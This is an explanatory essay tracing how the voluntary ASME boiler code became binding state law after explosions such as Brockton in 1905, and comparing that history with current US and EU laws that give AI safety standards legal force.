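# The ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code as a precedent for binding AI standards

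## Why did boilers keep exploding until Massachusetts wrote binding rules?

The ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code is a set of safety rules for designing, making and testing boilers and other pressurized containers. Volunteers in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, wrote the first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915. It was a voluntary standard, which nobody had a legal duty to follow, until American states made it law. That history is relevant to legislators now asking how to make voluntary AI safety standards binding. Before the code existed, governments, insurers and engineers had spent some ninety years trying other ways to prevent boiler explosions.

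### What happens when a boiler bursts

A boiler is a closed vessel that heats water under pressure to make steam or hot water. Pressure raises the temperature at which water boils. Water in an open pan at sea level boils at 212°F (100°C), but at 100 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure it stays liquid up to about 338°F (170°C). If the shell tears open, the pressure falls almost at once, leaving the water far too hot to remain liquid. Roughly an eighth of it flashes to steam, which fills about 1,600 times the space it did as water, so the contents expand to about two hundred times their original volume. Most of the destructive energy is stored in the hot water rather than the steam above it. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper Frank Fitch wrote for American insurers around 1916, mentions exploded boilers that travelled half a mile and more.

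Eighteenth-century boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom burst. Explosions became a problem with the high-pressure engines of the early 1800s, according to Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Owners left these engines to people who didn't know what pressure they were working at. Some attendants piled bricks on the safety valve to get more power, and one factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers overhead. Recorded British deaths from boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, partly because record-keeping improved.

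### A formula in France, self-regulation in Britain

In 1823, before France had suffered a boiler explosion of its own, its interior minister was alarmed by news from England and the United States and banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. The Academy's commission, which included Laplace and Ampère, proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two alloy plates that would melt at the temperature matching the maximum pressure, according to Jean-Baptiste Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. A state mining engineer in each département checked the boilers once a year.

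An official circular of 1828 went further and set the thickness of the metal by an equation, the first that Fressoz knows of to define the legal shape of a technical object:

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n its highest working pressure in atmospheres. One atmosphere comes off because the outside air pushes back. The force pulling a cylinder apart grows with both pressure and diameter, hence the multiplication, and the last term adds three millimetres whatever the size. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, needed plates 10.2 millimetres thick. The French aimed at a factor of safety of ten. (The factor of safety is the pressure at which engineers calculate that a boiler will burst, divided by the highest pressure at which its owner may run it.)

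Britain could not have done the same as easily. France had about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, while Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament took up the question in 1817. Applying a rule to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have given their owners an advantage. British manufacturers also argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that their own interest in avoiding explosions was enough protection.

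In 1855 a group of boiler owners, led by the engineer William Fairbairn, founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. The association inspected members' boilers, gave advice, and recommended a factor of safety of five. As Bartrip shows, Fairbairn also meant the association to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It refused at first to sell insurance because it believed insured owners would grow careless. From 1859, rivals that sold inspection and insurance together took much of its business.

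It is hard to say which approach worked better. In the 1860s Britain and France both had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, but British boilers inspected by insurers had only about two. Fressoz credits the insurers' engineers, who came several times a year, looked inside the boiler and tracked corrosion, whereas the French officials saw only the outside. Bartrip has reason to be more doubtful. Witnesses told Parliament that the firms paying for inspection were already the careful ones. In 1870 one insurance manager estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total, were under independent inspection. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy, and the chairman of one company knew of boilers that kept running after such a refusal, sometimes with disastrous results.

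Insurers lobbied against a compulsory inspection bill in 1869, and its sponsors withdrew it. The Boiler Explosions Act that the British Parliament passed in 1882 provided for inquiries after explosions but not for inspections beforehand. Deaths had nonetheless been falling since about 1870, perhaps because makers had moved from wrought iron to steel and improved their riveting. France scrapped its thickness formula in 1865 under pressure from industry.

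By the 1880s, boilers exploded far more often in the United States than in Britain, France or Germany. For 1882–92, Fressoz gives 20 explosions and 29 deaths per 10,000 boilers in the United States. Britain and France each had just under five explosions per 10,000 boilers, though France had about twice as many deaths (4.7 against 2.4). Germany had the lowest rates, with 2.2 explosions and 1.4 deaths.

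Part of the gap came from the many American boilers in remote sawmills, where the machinery was poor and hardly anyone checked it. The United States had three federal boiler acts, but they applied only to boats.

### The Steamboat Acts

On 25 April 1838 the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Ten weeks later the US Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers. It required district judges to appoint inspectors, who would examine each boiler every six months and certify whether it was "sound and fit for use". The act specified no test, minimum thickness or pressure limit. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note on the history of regulating new technologies, points out that judges knew little about steamboats, and that people who did know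 often had money in the business, which disqualified them from serving as inspectors. The act's strongest provision made a burst boiler count as evidence of negligence in lawsuits until the owner proved otherwise.

In August 1852, thirty-three days after the loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson River killed at least seventy people, the US Congress replaced vague boiler requirements with numerical ones. Inspectors had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated other sizes by comparison with that one. The French formula, then still in force, would have required plates nearly three times as thick for the same boiler. Ironmakers had to stamp their boiler plates, and engineers and pilots needed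 licences.

This second act had the President appoint nine supervising inspectors, who met at least once a year, made rules for the local boards and were supposed to resolve differences between them. The 2026 note is therefore a little unfair in faulting the act for having no central regulatory body, though no one was in charge of the nine inspectors. The act also exempted ferries and tugs, and enforcement was weak. When the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi in April 1865, killing an estimated 1,700 people or more, it had a badly patched boiler and was carrying far more passengers than it was built for.

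In February 1871 the US Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on steam vessels. The act put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole inspection service and extended regulation to ferries, tugs and freight boats.

Judging by the statistics, the acts deserve moderate credit for reducing explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of the western rivers, found that the 1852 law cut explosions dramatically at first and the 1838 law did not, as one would expect if exact requirements work better than vague ones. But it also found that steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer from the start, and that federal research into boiler technology may have helped more than regulation did.

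None of this applied to factory boilers, because all three acts worked by withholding a vessel's papers, which factories did not have.

### Insurance with an inspector attached

On land, the main check on boiler safety came from a private company, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Founded in 1866 according to Fitch (1867 according to Fressoz), it was the first boiler insurer in the United States and the only one for seventeen years. It followed the English model. Customers paid between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured each year, with higher rates for higher pressures. For example, a plant with two boilers, $4,000 of cover and a pressure of 80 pounds paid $40 a year.

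By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premium income, and he thought cutting it would increase losses by more than it saved. His figures, taken from Hartford's journal *The Locomotive*, show that inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. An insurer that catches a cracked plate in time avoids a claim, so insurers shared the public's interest in preventing explosions.

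They coincided only in part. Early policies covered the boiler, machinery and building up to fixed sums. Insurers only later covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. Insurance was also voluntary, so where no state or local law required inspection, an owner who never applied for insurance or was refused it could keep running his boiler uninspected. Fressoz judges that Hartford never drew enough customers to reduce the national risk as the British companies had.

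It would be natural to expect, then, that the disaster behind the Massachusetts law involved one of these uninspected boilers. It did not.

### Brockton, 20 March 1905

R. B. Grover & Company made the Emerson shoe in Brockton, Massachusetts. The fullest early account of the boiler explosion at its factory is *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published a month later in Hartford's magazine, The Locomotive. Hartford's own inspector had passed the boiler, so the article's opinions call for more caution than its measurements.

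The factory had a larger boiler, No. 1, and an older reserve, No. 2, dating from 1891. No. 2 was six feet across and seventeen feet long. The inspector went inside it on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. As far as the records show, it then stood cold until Sunday 19 March 1905, when the staff lit it and took No. 1 out of service.

A few minutes before eight on Monday morning, boiler No. 2 burst along a lengthwise seam near its rear end. Most of the boiler flew 211 feet. The explosion flattened the boiler house, one wing of the factory and much of another. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the section that collapsed. Fire broke out within minutes, probably from the open gas jets that shoemaking required, and was fueled by dry timber, leaking gas, naphtha and oil-soaked floors. The collapse had broken the sprinkler pipes. Many people who had survived the collapse burned to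 death before rescuers could free them.

The Locomotive counted 58 dead and 117 others injured. Fitch gives the same total, with 175 injured "of whom 58 died". *The Grover Disaster*, written a century later by the local historian Derek Canavan, gives 150 injured besides the dead, but there is no obvious reason to prefer that figure. The date sometimes given, 10 March, is wrong.

Accounts also differ on the cause. In 1905 the experts blamed the seam. The maker had overlapped the edges of the plates and riveted through both, forming a lap joint. Cracks in a lap joint start where the plates touch and can run a long way through the metal before they break the surface. Until then they can't be seen from either side and usually don't leak. At the inquest on 29 March, five boiler experts (two state inspectors and three from insurance companies) agreed that no known test could find such a crack.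 Low water, the usual suspected cause, was ruled out because Massachusetts law required a plug that would melt if the water fell too far, and this boiler's plug was intact. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but said that whoever had devised that type of boiler was morally to blame.

Canavan instead describes an overworked boiler, built to serve three floors but used for four after the company added a storey. He concedes that no evidence shows whether the engineers dealt with the extra load. Overwork also does not fit well with the fact that the boiler had been cold for almost three months, although hard use in earlier years might have lengthened an existing crack. Hartford stood to gain from a defect that no inspector could have caught, but the state's inspectors gave the same evidence, and the seam remains the better explanation.

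If so, the Grover explosion was a different kind of failure from those that voluntary inspection had not reached. The boiler was insured and had recently been inspected internally. It had the safety plug required by law and an engineer whom nobody accused of neglect. The weakness lay in a design that makers were free to sell, so removing it required a rule about how to build boilers rather than better inspection.

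### The Massachusetts board

Massachusetts already had a Boiler Inspection Department within its District Police under an act of 1895, ten years before the Grover disaster. According to Canavan, the state passed the strictest boiler laws in the country in the months after the disaster, when the governor was William Douglas, a Brockton shoe manufacturer.

Legislation came more slowly than that. In 1907, two years later, the Massachusetts Senate was still considering a bill for the "better protection of stationary boilers against explosion". The House had a resolve to fund steam boiler investigations and a bill to make insurers send the police a detailed return on every boiler they inspected. Histories usually date the law that created the Board of Boiler Rules to 1907, after a second shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906. The state legislature passed another act on the operation and inspection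 of boilers in 1908.

Grover alone probably does not explain the Massachusetts law. Congress acted within thirty-three days of the *Henry Clay* disaster, so a single shock can produce a statute quickly, if it produces one at all. In Britain, by contrast, explosions killed hundreds of people a decade without leading to compulsory inspection. Bartrip argues that no important group consistently wanted it, while owners and insurers had reasons to resist. Massachusetts in 1907 had a state inspection force, a recent explosion and several bills under consideration. Apart from horror, Grover seems to have added the testimony at the inquest. Once insurance inspectors had sworn that they could not detect this defect, it was much harder to argue that inspection was enough.

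The resulting board is a state body, not an ASME committee. Under the current statute, the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, the state fire marshal appoints its members. The chair is the state's chief of inspections or one of its boiler inspectors, and the other members are an operating engineer and one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers. Legislators have amended the law since it was first passed (it now covers nuclear reactor vessels), so its wording doesn't prove how the board was originally set up.

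The board's powers today cover what inspection in 1905 could not. A companion section, the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, directs the board to make rules for the construction, installation and inspection of boilers, and for working out the pressure at which each may safely run. The board can also prescribe tests of the materials. It may write the rules itself or "adopt rules formulated by a recognized engineering organization", which then bind every owner and maker the law covers.

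## What did the 1914 code require, and how did states make it law?

Other governments soon followed Massachusetts, each with its own boiler rules. Don Cook, a California state safety engineer, writes in his history *A Century as a Jurisdiction* that Ohio wrote the next state code and Michigan the one after that. Detroit had city rules dating from 1910. A boiler had to meet the requirements of the state where it was used, so a manufacturer selling in several states had to satisfy all of them, which was difficult and expensive. Paul Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes Charles Gorton, who chaired a lobbying group called the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, on a boiler that carried twenty-two stamps to show which standards it met.

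Manufacturers had tried to agree on a standard before. In 1889 their trade association adopted the specifications of Hartford, the boiler insurer, and renamed them the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. States were free to ignore the specifications and wrote their own.

### The committee and its opponents

Edward Meier, the president of ASME in 1911, also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. He proposed a common code, according to ASME, and on 15 September the society appointed a committee to write one. Its chairman, the consulting engineer John Stevens, had sat on the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules.

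The other seven members were three boiler manufacturers (Meier among them), two professors, an insurance engineer and a steel producer. They also took advice from seventeen engineers, whose names and interests appear in the code as reprinted in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916). Eight of the advisers represented particular kinds of boiler or their makers, four came from ASME's railroad sub-committee, two represented boiler users, one represented insurers, and nobody represented the men who tended boilers.

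The boiler-tube makers approved the specification for tubes in September 1914, and ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) came out as a preprint that year. The committee submitted its final report on 13 February 1915. Meier had died by then. ASME published the code that spring as a single book of 114 pages, still dated 1914.

Among the code's opponents, ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions engineers and company officials who found it too complicated or too much like regulation, manufacturers who opposed limits on pressure, and railroad managers who wanted different inspection requirements than those for stationary boilers. The angriest was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, who wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against its "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage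 his company. The code was still a voluntary standard, but Parker evidently expected it to become law.

The committee told ASME's council that it had tried to spare users and manufacturers "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". As a result, the rules applied only to stationary boilers, and boilers already in use had a separate and mostly gentler set. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* dates the first section on locomotives to 1921, so the railroads seem to have got much of what they wanted. The code did not cover pressure vessels until 1925, although they were in the committee's title. The committee also asked for a permanent successor that would revise the code and hear all interested parties at least once every two years.

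Most of what is known about these disputes comes from ASME, which isn't a neutral source. *The True Harnessing of Steam* even wrongly credits the society with setting up the Massachusetts board. Eugene Ferguson wrote in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession* (1987) that he knew of only one history of such codes that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial.

### How much pressure a shell could carry

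The central rule in the code fixed the highest pressure at which an owner could run a boiler:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

P is the allowable pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, TS is the tensile strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate in inches, E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, R is the inside radius in inches, and FS is the factor of safety. The factor of safety for new boilers was 5, the same as Fairbairn had advised British owners to use.

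The formula follows from a balance of forces. In a ring of the shell one inch long, steam pushes the two halves apart with a force of P × 2R, and the metal on the two sides can resist with at most 2t × TS. Setting these equal gives the bursting pressure of a seamless shell, TS × t ÷ R. The formula multiplies this pressure by E because real shells had seams, and then divides by the factor of safety.

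Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam relative to solid plate. It is less than 1 because rivet holes remove metal. To find it, an engineer calculated the force needed to break the joint in each possible way and divided the lowest result by the strength of the solid plate. One example in the code has a single row of rivets, 1⅝ inches apart, joining quarter-inch plates. A solid strip of that width would hold 22,343 pounds. The rivet would shear at 16,332 pounds, the plate in front of it would crush at 16,328, and the plate between the holes would tear at 12,890, so the joint is about 58 per cent as strong as the plate. The best joint in the examples, with five rows of rivets on each side of the seam, reaches 96 per cent.

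Now take a boiler with a radius of 36 inches, the size of the one that exploded at the Grover factory, made of half-inch plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi. With a joint efficiency of 0.70, the allowable pressure is

55,000 × 0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (36 × 5) = about 107 psi.

With an efficiency of 0.90, the allowable pressure is 137.5 psi, so a better seam allows nearly 30 per cent more pressure with the same steel. The US steamboat law of 1852 did not account for the seam. The ASME formula was still in Wisconsin's 1957 state rules, which are in the Wisconsin Legislature's archive.

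### Lap seams and old boilers

For a new boiler of that size, the 107 psi figure is hypothetical, because it is based on an efficiency of 0.70, which is typical of a lap joint, and the code did not allow lap joints on boilers that large. Power boilers more than 36 inches in diameter had to have butt and double-strap joints, in which the plate edges meet without overlapping and steel strips cover the seam inside and out. Smaller power boilers could have lap joints, but at no more than 100 psi, and low-pressure steam heating boilers could have them up to 60 inches in diameter. These rules would have excluded the Grover boiler. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Inspection of Riveted Boilers* shows that the same limits were still in ASME's 1971 edition.

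Thousands of lap-seam boilers were already in use, and scrapping them all would have been very expensive. The code let owners keep them and set their allowed pressure by the same formula, with a different factor of safety. It allowed no pressure on a boiler with a crack along its lengthwise seam. That rule covered only visible cracks, but a larger factor of safety for older lap-seam boilers gave some protection against hidden ones.

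States did not agree on how much larger the factor of safety should be for older boilers. If the boiler in the example were more than twenty years old and had a lap seam with an efficiency of 0.70, the factors in Cook's table of state rules around 1921 would let its owner run it at about 119 psi in Missouri, 97 in California and 89 in Massachusetts. Rules became uniform first for new boilers, which manufacturers shipped across state lines.

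### Turning the book into law

California shows how a state could make the code binding. In 1913 its legislature gave the Industrial Accident Commission the job of writing safety standards, so technical details could be changed without another act. The commission set up one committee in San Francisco and another in Los Angeles. Their members came from boiler makers, big users such as Standard Oil, insurers, city government and, unlike ASME's committee, boiler operators' unions. The commission held public hearings in the autumn of 1916, and its boiler orders came into force on 1 January 1917.

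California's draft orders made the 1914 code "a part of these Orders" and reprinted it in full, changing only the rules for existing boilers. The 1925 revision instead used incorporation by reference, in which a law makes a standard binding by naming it. The revision listed where readers could buy the code, and Californians who wanted their own copy of the main construction rules now had to pay $1.30 plus postage.

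Under the draft orders, a new boiler had to go through several checks:

1. The manufacturer built it to the code and tested it with water at one and a half times its allowable pressure.
2. The manufacturer stamped it with ASME's symbol, a serial number and the builder's name.
3. An inspector who had passed the commission's examination checked and stamped it before anyone installed it.
4. An inspector examined it inside and out every year and issued a certificate stating the highest pressure allowed.
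5. The owner posted the certificate under glass in the boiler room and could not exceed that pressure.

A boiler without the ASME stamp could enter the state only if the commission and another certified inspector inspected it jointly and it had a factor of safety of at least 6. A higher factor lowers the allowable pressure, so an unstamped boiler could run at only five-sixths of the pressure allowed for the same boiler with a stamp, which gave buyers a good reason to ask for the stamp.

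The inspector could work for an insurance company. California exempted insured boilers from state inspection if the insurer's inspectors passed the examination, followed the orders and reported to the commission within 21 days. These inspectors became what the trade now calls authorized inspectors, whose approval the law accepts although the state does not employ them. Insurers also had to tell the commission when they refused or cancelled a boiler's insurance. This alerted a regulator who could stop the boiler from operating, which an insurer's refusal had not done in Victorian Britain.

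The only objection Cook records to using the ASME code came from western boiler makers, who feared that eastern firms would take over the market. The predicted harm did not come. Cook reports that California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30 per cent more cheaply. The United States fought in the First World War during those three years, so the code probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

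### The other early adopters

Wisconsin adopted boiler rules before California did, in December 1914, when ASME had not yet finished its code. According to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1956), the state amended its rules on 29 November 1915 to bring them closer to the ASME code. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) kept ASME's paragraph numbers. New York applied the rules for existing boilers from 1 July 1917 and gave manufacturers until 1 January 1918 to comply with those for new ones.

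Cook's table shows Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Missouri also using the ASME standard for new boilers, under rules dated between 1916 and 1919. Massachusetts, where the movement had started and Stevens had learned the work, still used its own rules in 1919. Perhaps a state that already had a working code had less to gain by switching.

States also differed in how closely they tied themselves to ASME. A bill in the Maine Legislature required the state's board to write rules that conformed "as nearly as practicable" to the ASME code and to the society's later amendments and interpretations. That is a stronger commitment than adopting one edition, because the state's rules are supposed to change when ASME's do.

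### Keeping the states together

Officials in two states that had adopted the same code could still read a paragraph differently, so in June 1915 ASME set up a procedure for issuing interpretations. In October 1916 it formed a conference committee made up only of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. This formally connected the officials who had to enforce the rules with the engineers who wrote them. Gorton, who had advised the code committee on steel heating boilers, led the society that campaigned for uniform state laws, so the people asking legislatures for regulation included men from the industry that would have to obey it.

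A state that accepted the code could still refuse to recognize an inspector examined elsewhere, so a boiler inspected at the factory might need another inspection at its destination. In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began planning an organization to set the same qualifications for inspectors everywhere. Myers and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors on 2 December, according to the National Board's *Our First 100 Years*. ASME's chronology gives February 1919, but the National Board is the better authority on its own founding.

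Myers summed up the National Board's aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The board's first general meeting, in Detroit in February 1921, coincided with a session of ASME's code committee, and Myers became the board's first delegate to that committee. The board let manufacturers register their boilers and file data reports on them. According to Brennan, the original fees ranged from 25 cents for the smallest boilers to $3 for the largest. By 1924, 75 manufacturers had permission to register, 338 inspectors held the board's commission and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

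The National Board's members got their legal powers from their own states and cities, not from the federal government, and uniformity depended on their continued cooperation. California, for example, required a score of 75 per cent on the board's examination from 1925. States without a boiler law were outside the system, some for a very long time.

### Thirty years in South Carolina

South Carolina passed its Boiler Safety Act in 2005, ninety years after ASME published the code. The effort took 30 years and 20 bills, the first 19 of which never got out of committee. The National Board, which campaigned for the act, gives a fairly candid account of why those bills failed.

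Businesses that used pressure equipment opposed the bills, and state senate rules let a single senator hold one up. Supporters wrote letters and testified at hearings but apparently never met with the businesses to learn their objections. They also had no local accident figures to show legislators, because without a law nobody had to report accidents.

The main obstacle was opposition from users of pressure vessels, who did not want the state to regulate the vessels, so the bill that passed left them out. One earlier bill had also left them out and failed, so the concession alone was probably not enough. This time the sponsors also met the main interest groups before introducing the bill, and no organized opposition remained. After the senate passed the bill, an explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, a 47-year-old boiler operator. His family pressed legislators and the governor to act.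 Governor Mark Sanford, who had promised to resist excessive regulation, let the bill become law on 18 May 2005 without signing it.

South Carolina's act requires new installations to follow generally accepted national engineering standards, and following the most recent edition of the ASME code counts as proof that they do. The state thus agreed in advance to accept editions that nobody had yet written. New boilers must also be registered with the National Board. An owner with an unusual design can instead get a special permit by showing, on the balance of the evidence, that it is as safe as one that follows the regulations.

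The act has large gaps. It exempts all pressure vessels. It also exempts boilers used in manufacturing or to generate electricity if their owners file inspection reports on time. A boiler in a shoe factory would probably be exempt from most of the act.

### How many states use the code today?

The usual figure of 49 of the 50 states comes from an ASME history page written after the 2001 edition of the code and before South Carolina acted. Adding South Carolina would make 50, but ASME and the National Board are now less exact. ASME's *Engineering History* says that "most US states and territories and Canadian provinces" wrote the code into law. As of August 2026, the National Board's *About Us* page describes the board's members as the chief inspectors of "most U.S. states", the Canadian provinces and territories, and many large American cities.

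National Board membership is evidence of enforcement, but it doesn't show how many states have adopted the code. States that do adopt it also adopt different versions. A report to the Wisconsin Legislature from about 2011 found that all four neighbouring states had incorporated ASME's boiler code by reference, but each named particular editions and added its own amendments.

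## How are voluntary AI standards being turned into law?

Arguments about regulating AI rarely mention steam boilers, and they seem almost never to mention the ASME code. Keith Lindsey's 2026 law-review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, makes the fullest use of boiler history, basing its argument on the federal Steamboat Acts. Its target is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The bill would have required developers to assess the risk of catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

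Lindsey likens SB 1047 to the vague act of 1838 because the bill left important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. Lindsey calls instead for precise rules, a central authority, and regulation of how people use AI as well as how companies build it.

The comparison with 1838 isn't very convincing, because Congress had left each inspector to decide alone what was safe, whereas SB 1047 would have left the details to central bodies, much as Massachusetts gave its boiler rules to a board. Lindsey's own evidence also shows the danger of fixing precise numbers in a statute. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. From 2027, the agency could have changed the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold. One forecast had the cost of that much computing falling from about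 $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have stopped covering new models that were just as powerful.

Other writers come close to using the boiler code as a precedent for AI standards. Nancy Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* is about software in general. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to American fire and building codes, which private bodies write and which have no legal force until state or local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, because insurers reinforce the codes through their prices. This resembles the history of the ASME code, but it is one argument in an article about insurance.

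There is no established school of thought comparing AI standards with the ASME code. AI is more often compared with other things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025) lists cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, electricity, books and the internet. Comparisons with nuclear regulation are common enough to have their own literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

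Legislators have meanwhile found several ways to give voluntary AI standards legal force.

### A duty to follow your own framework

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety framework describes the severe harms a company's models might cause, how the company tests for them and what it does to prevent them. Leading companies were already writing these documents voluntarily.

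One clause connects the frameworks to outside standards. It requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Rafal Fryc's survey of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum. On that reading, a developer could answer that it incorporates none.

The developer therefore writes the technical content, and no outsider has to check it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks, reports that California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. Developers only have to say whether they used any. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

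New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also lost its requirement for outside evaluation before it reached the governor. Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. Judging by the bills CSIS compared, the most demanding proposals failed, and the laws that passed mostly mirror what companies already do. For instance, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York include the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

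### Protection for following a named standard

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives developers and deployers of AI an affirmative defence if they comply with the AI Risk Management Framework or another nationally or internationally recognized framework. A defendant who proves an affirmative defence escapes liability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI.

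This is a form of safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. Nobody has to check compliance beforehand. Ignoring the framework isn't illegal, but a company that does so can't use this defense if the attorney general sues it over something else.

Colorado's AI Act, SB 205, originally required companies deploying AI to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organization) or a recognized equivalent. It also gave them a defence in actions brought by the attorney general. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards, so Colorado is a better example of how to draft such a clause than of how one works in practice.

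Both laws rely on standards for managing an organization. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, 2025) supports private standards but warns that NIST's framework does not address many technical questions and was never meant to be complete. A company with good procedures could perhaps qualify for the Texas defence even if its model is dangerous.

Fryc finds that most bills also leave open which other frameworks count, though a New York bill, S 1169, would let the attorney general decide. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont offer a larger reward, protection from product-liability suits. To earn it, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet describing the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave).

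How much that protection is worth depends on what courts would do without it. Fryc thinks following NIST or ISO standards can decide most strict-liability cases, in which the injured person need not prove carelessness. But *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance was almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance was rarely enough by itself to make a company liable.

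Hurwitz and Lu's sample was fairly small, but they are probably right, because Fryc's own list of exceptions includes manufacturers that met industry standards and still could not show good faith. If they are right, a company that wants certainty needs a statute.

### Federal rules with state penalties

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but three states have prepared for one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a state agency first recognizes a federal law, regulation or guidance document as at least roughly equivalent to the state's own requirement. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal version, and the state treats it as compliant as long as it does. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it has violated state law.

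In California and New York this applies only to reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and independent audits.

Federal guidance is not normally binding, but a developer that chose to follow it under one of these clauses could face state penalties for departing from it. That would be an unusual kind of incorporation by reference, in which the federal government writes the text, the state enforces it and each company decides whether to accept it.

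### Harmonised standards and a code of practice in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives private standards the clearest legal effect of all these laws. Under Article 40, AI systems that meet harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements those standards cover. Harmonised standards are specifications that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for AI.

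A company may ignore the standards, but it then has to show by other means that it complies with the law. Providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance before sale, and national authorities police the market afterwards.

The EU passed its law before the standards existed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) cites this proposal in describing how several governments have shifted their attention from AI's risks to its economic benefits.

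In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts had drafted for the Commission. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Those who don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has taken 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act, but not for breaking the code.

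### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of these called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

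The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards. They may need that month to prepare, but it is unclear what they could audit against until the standards are in place.

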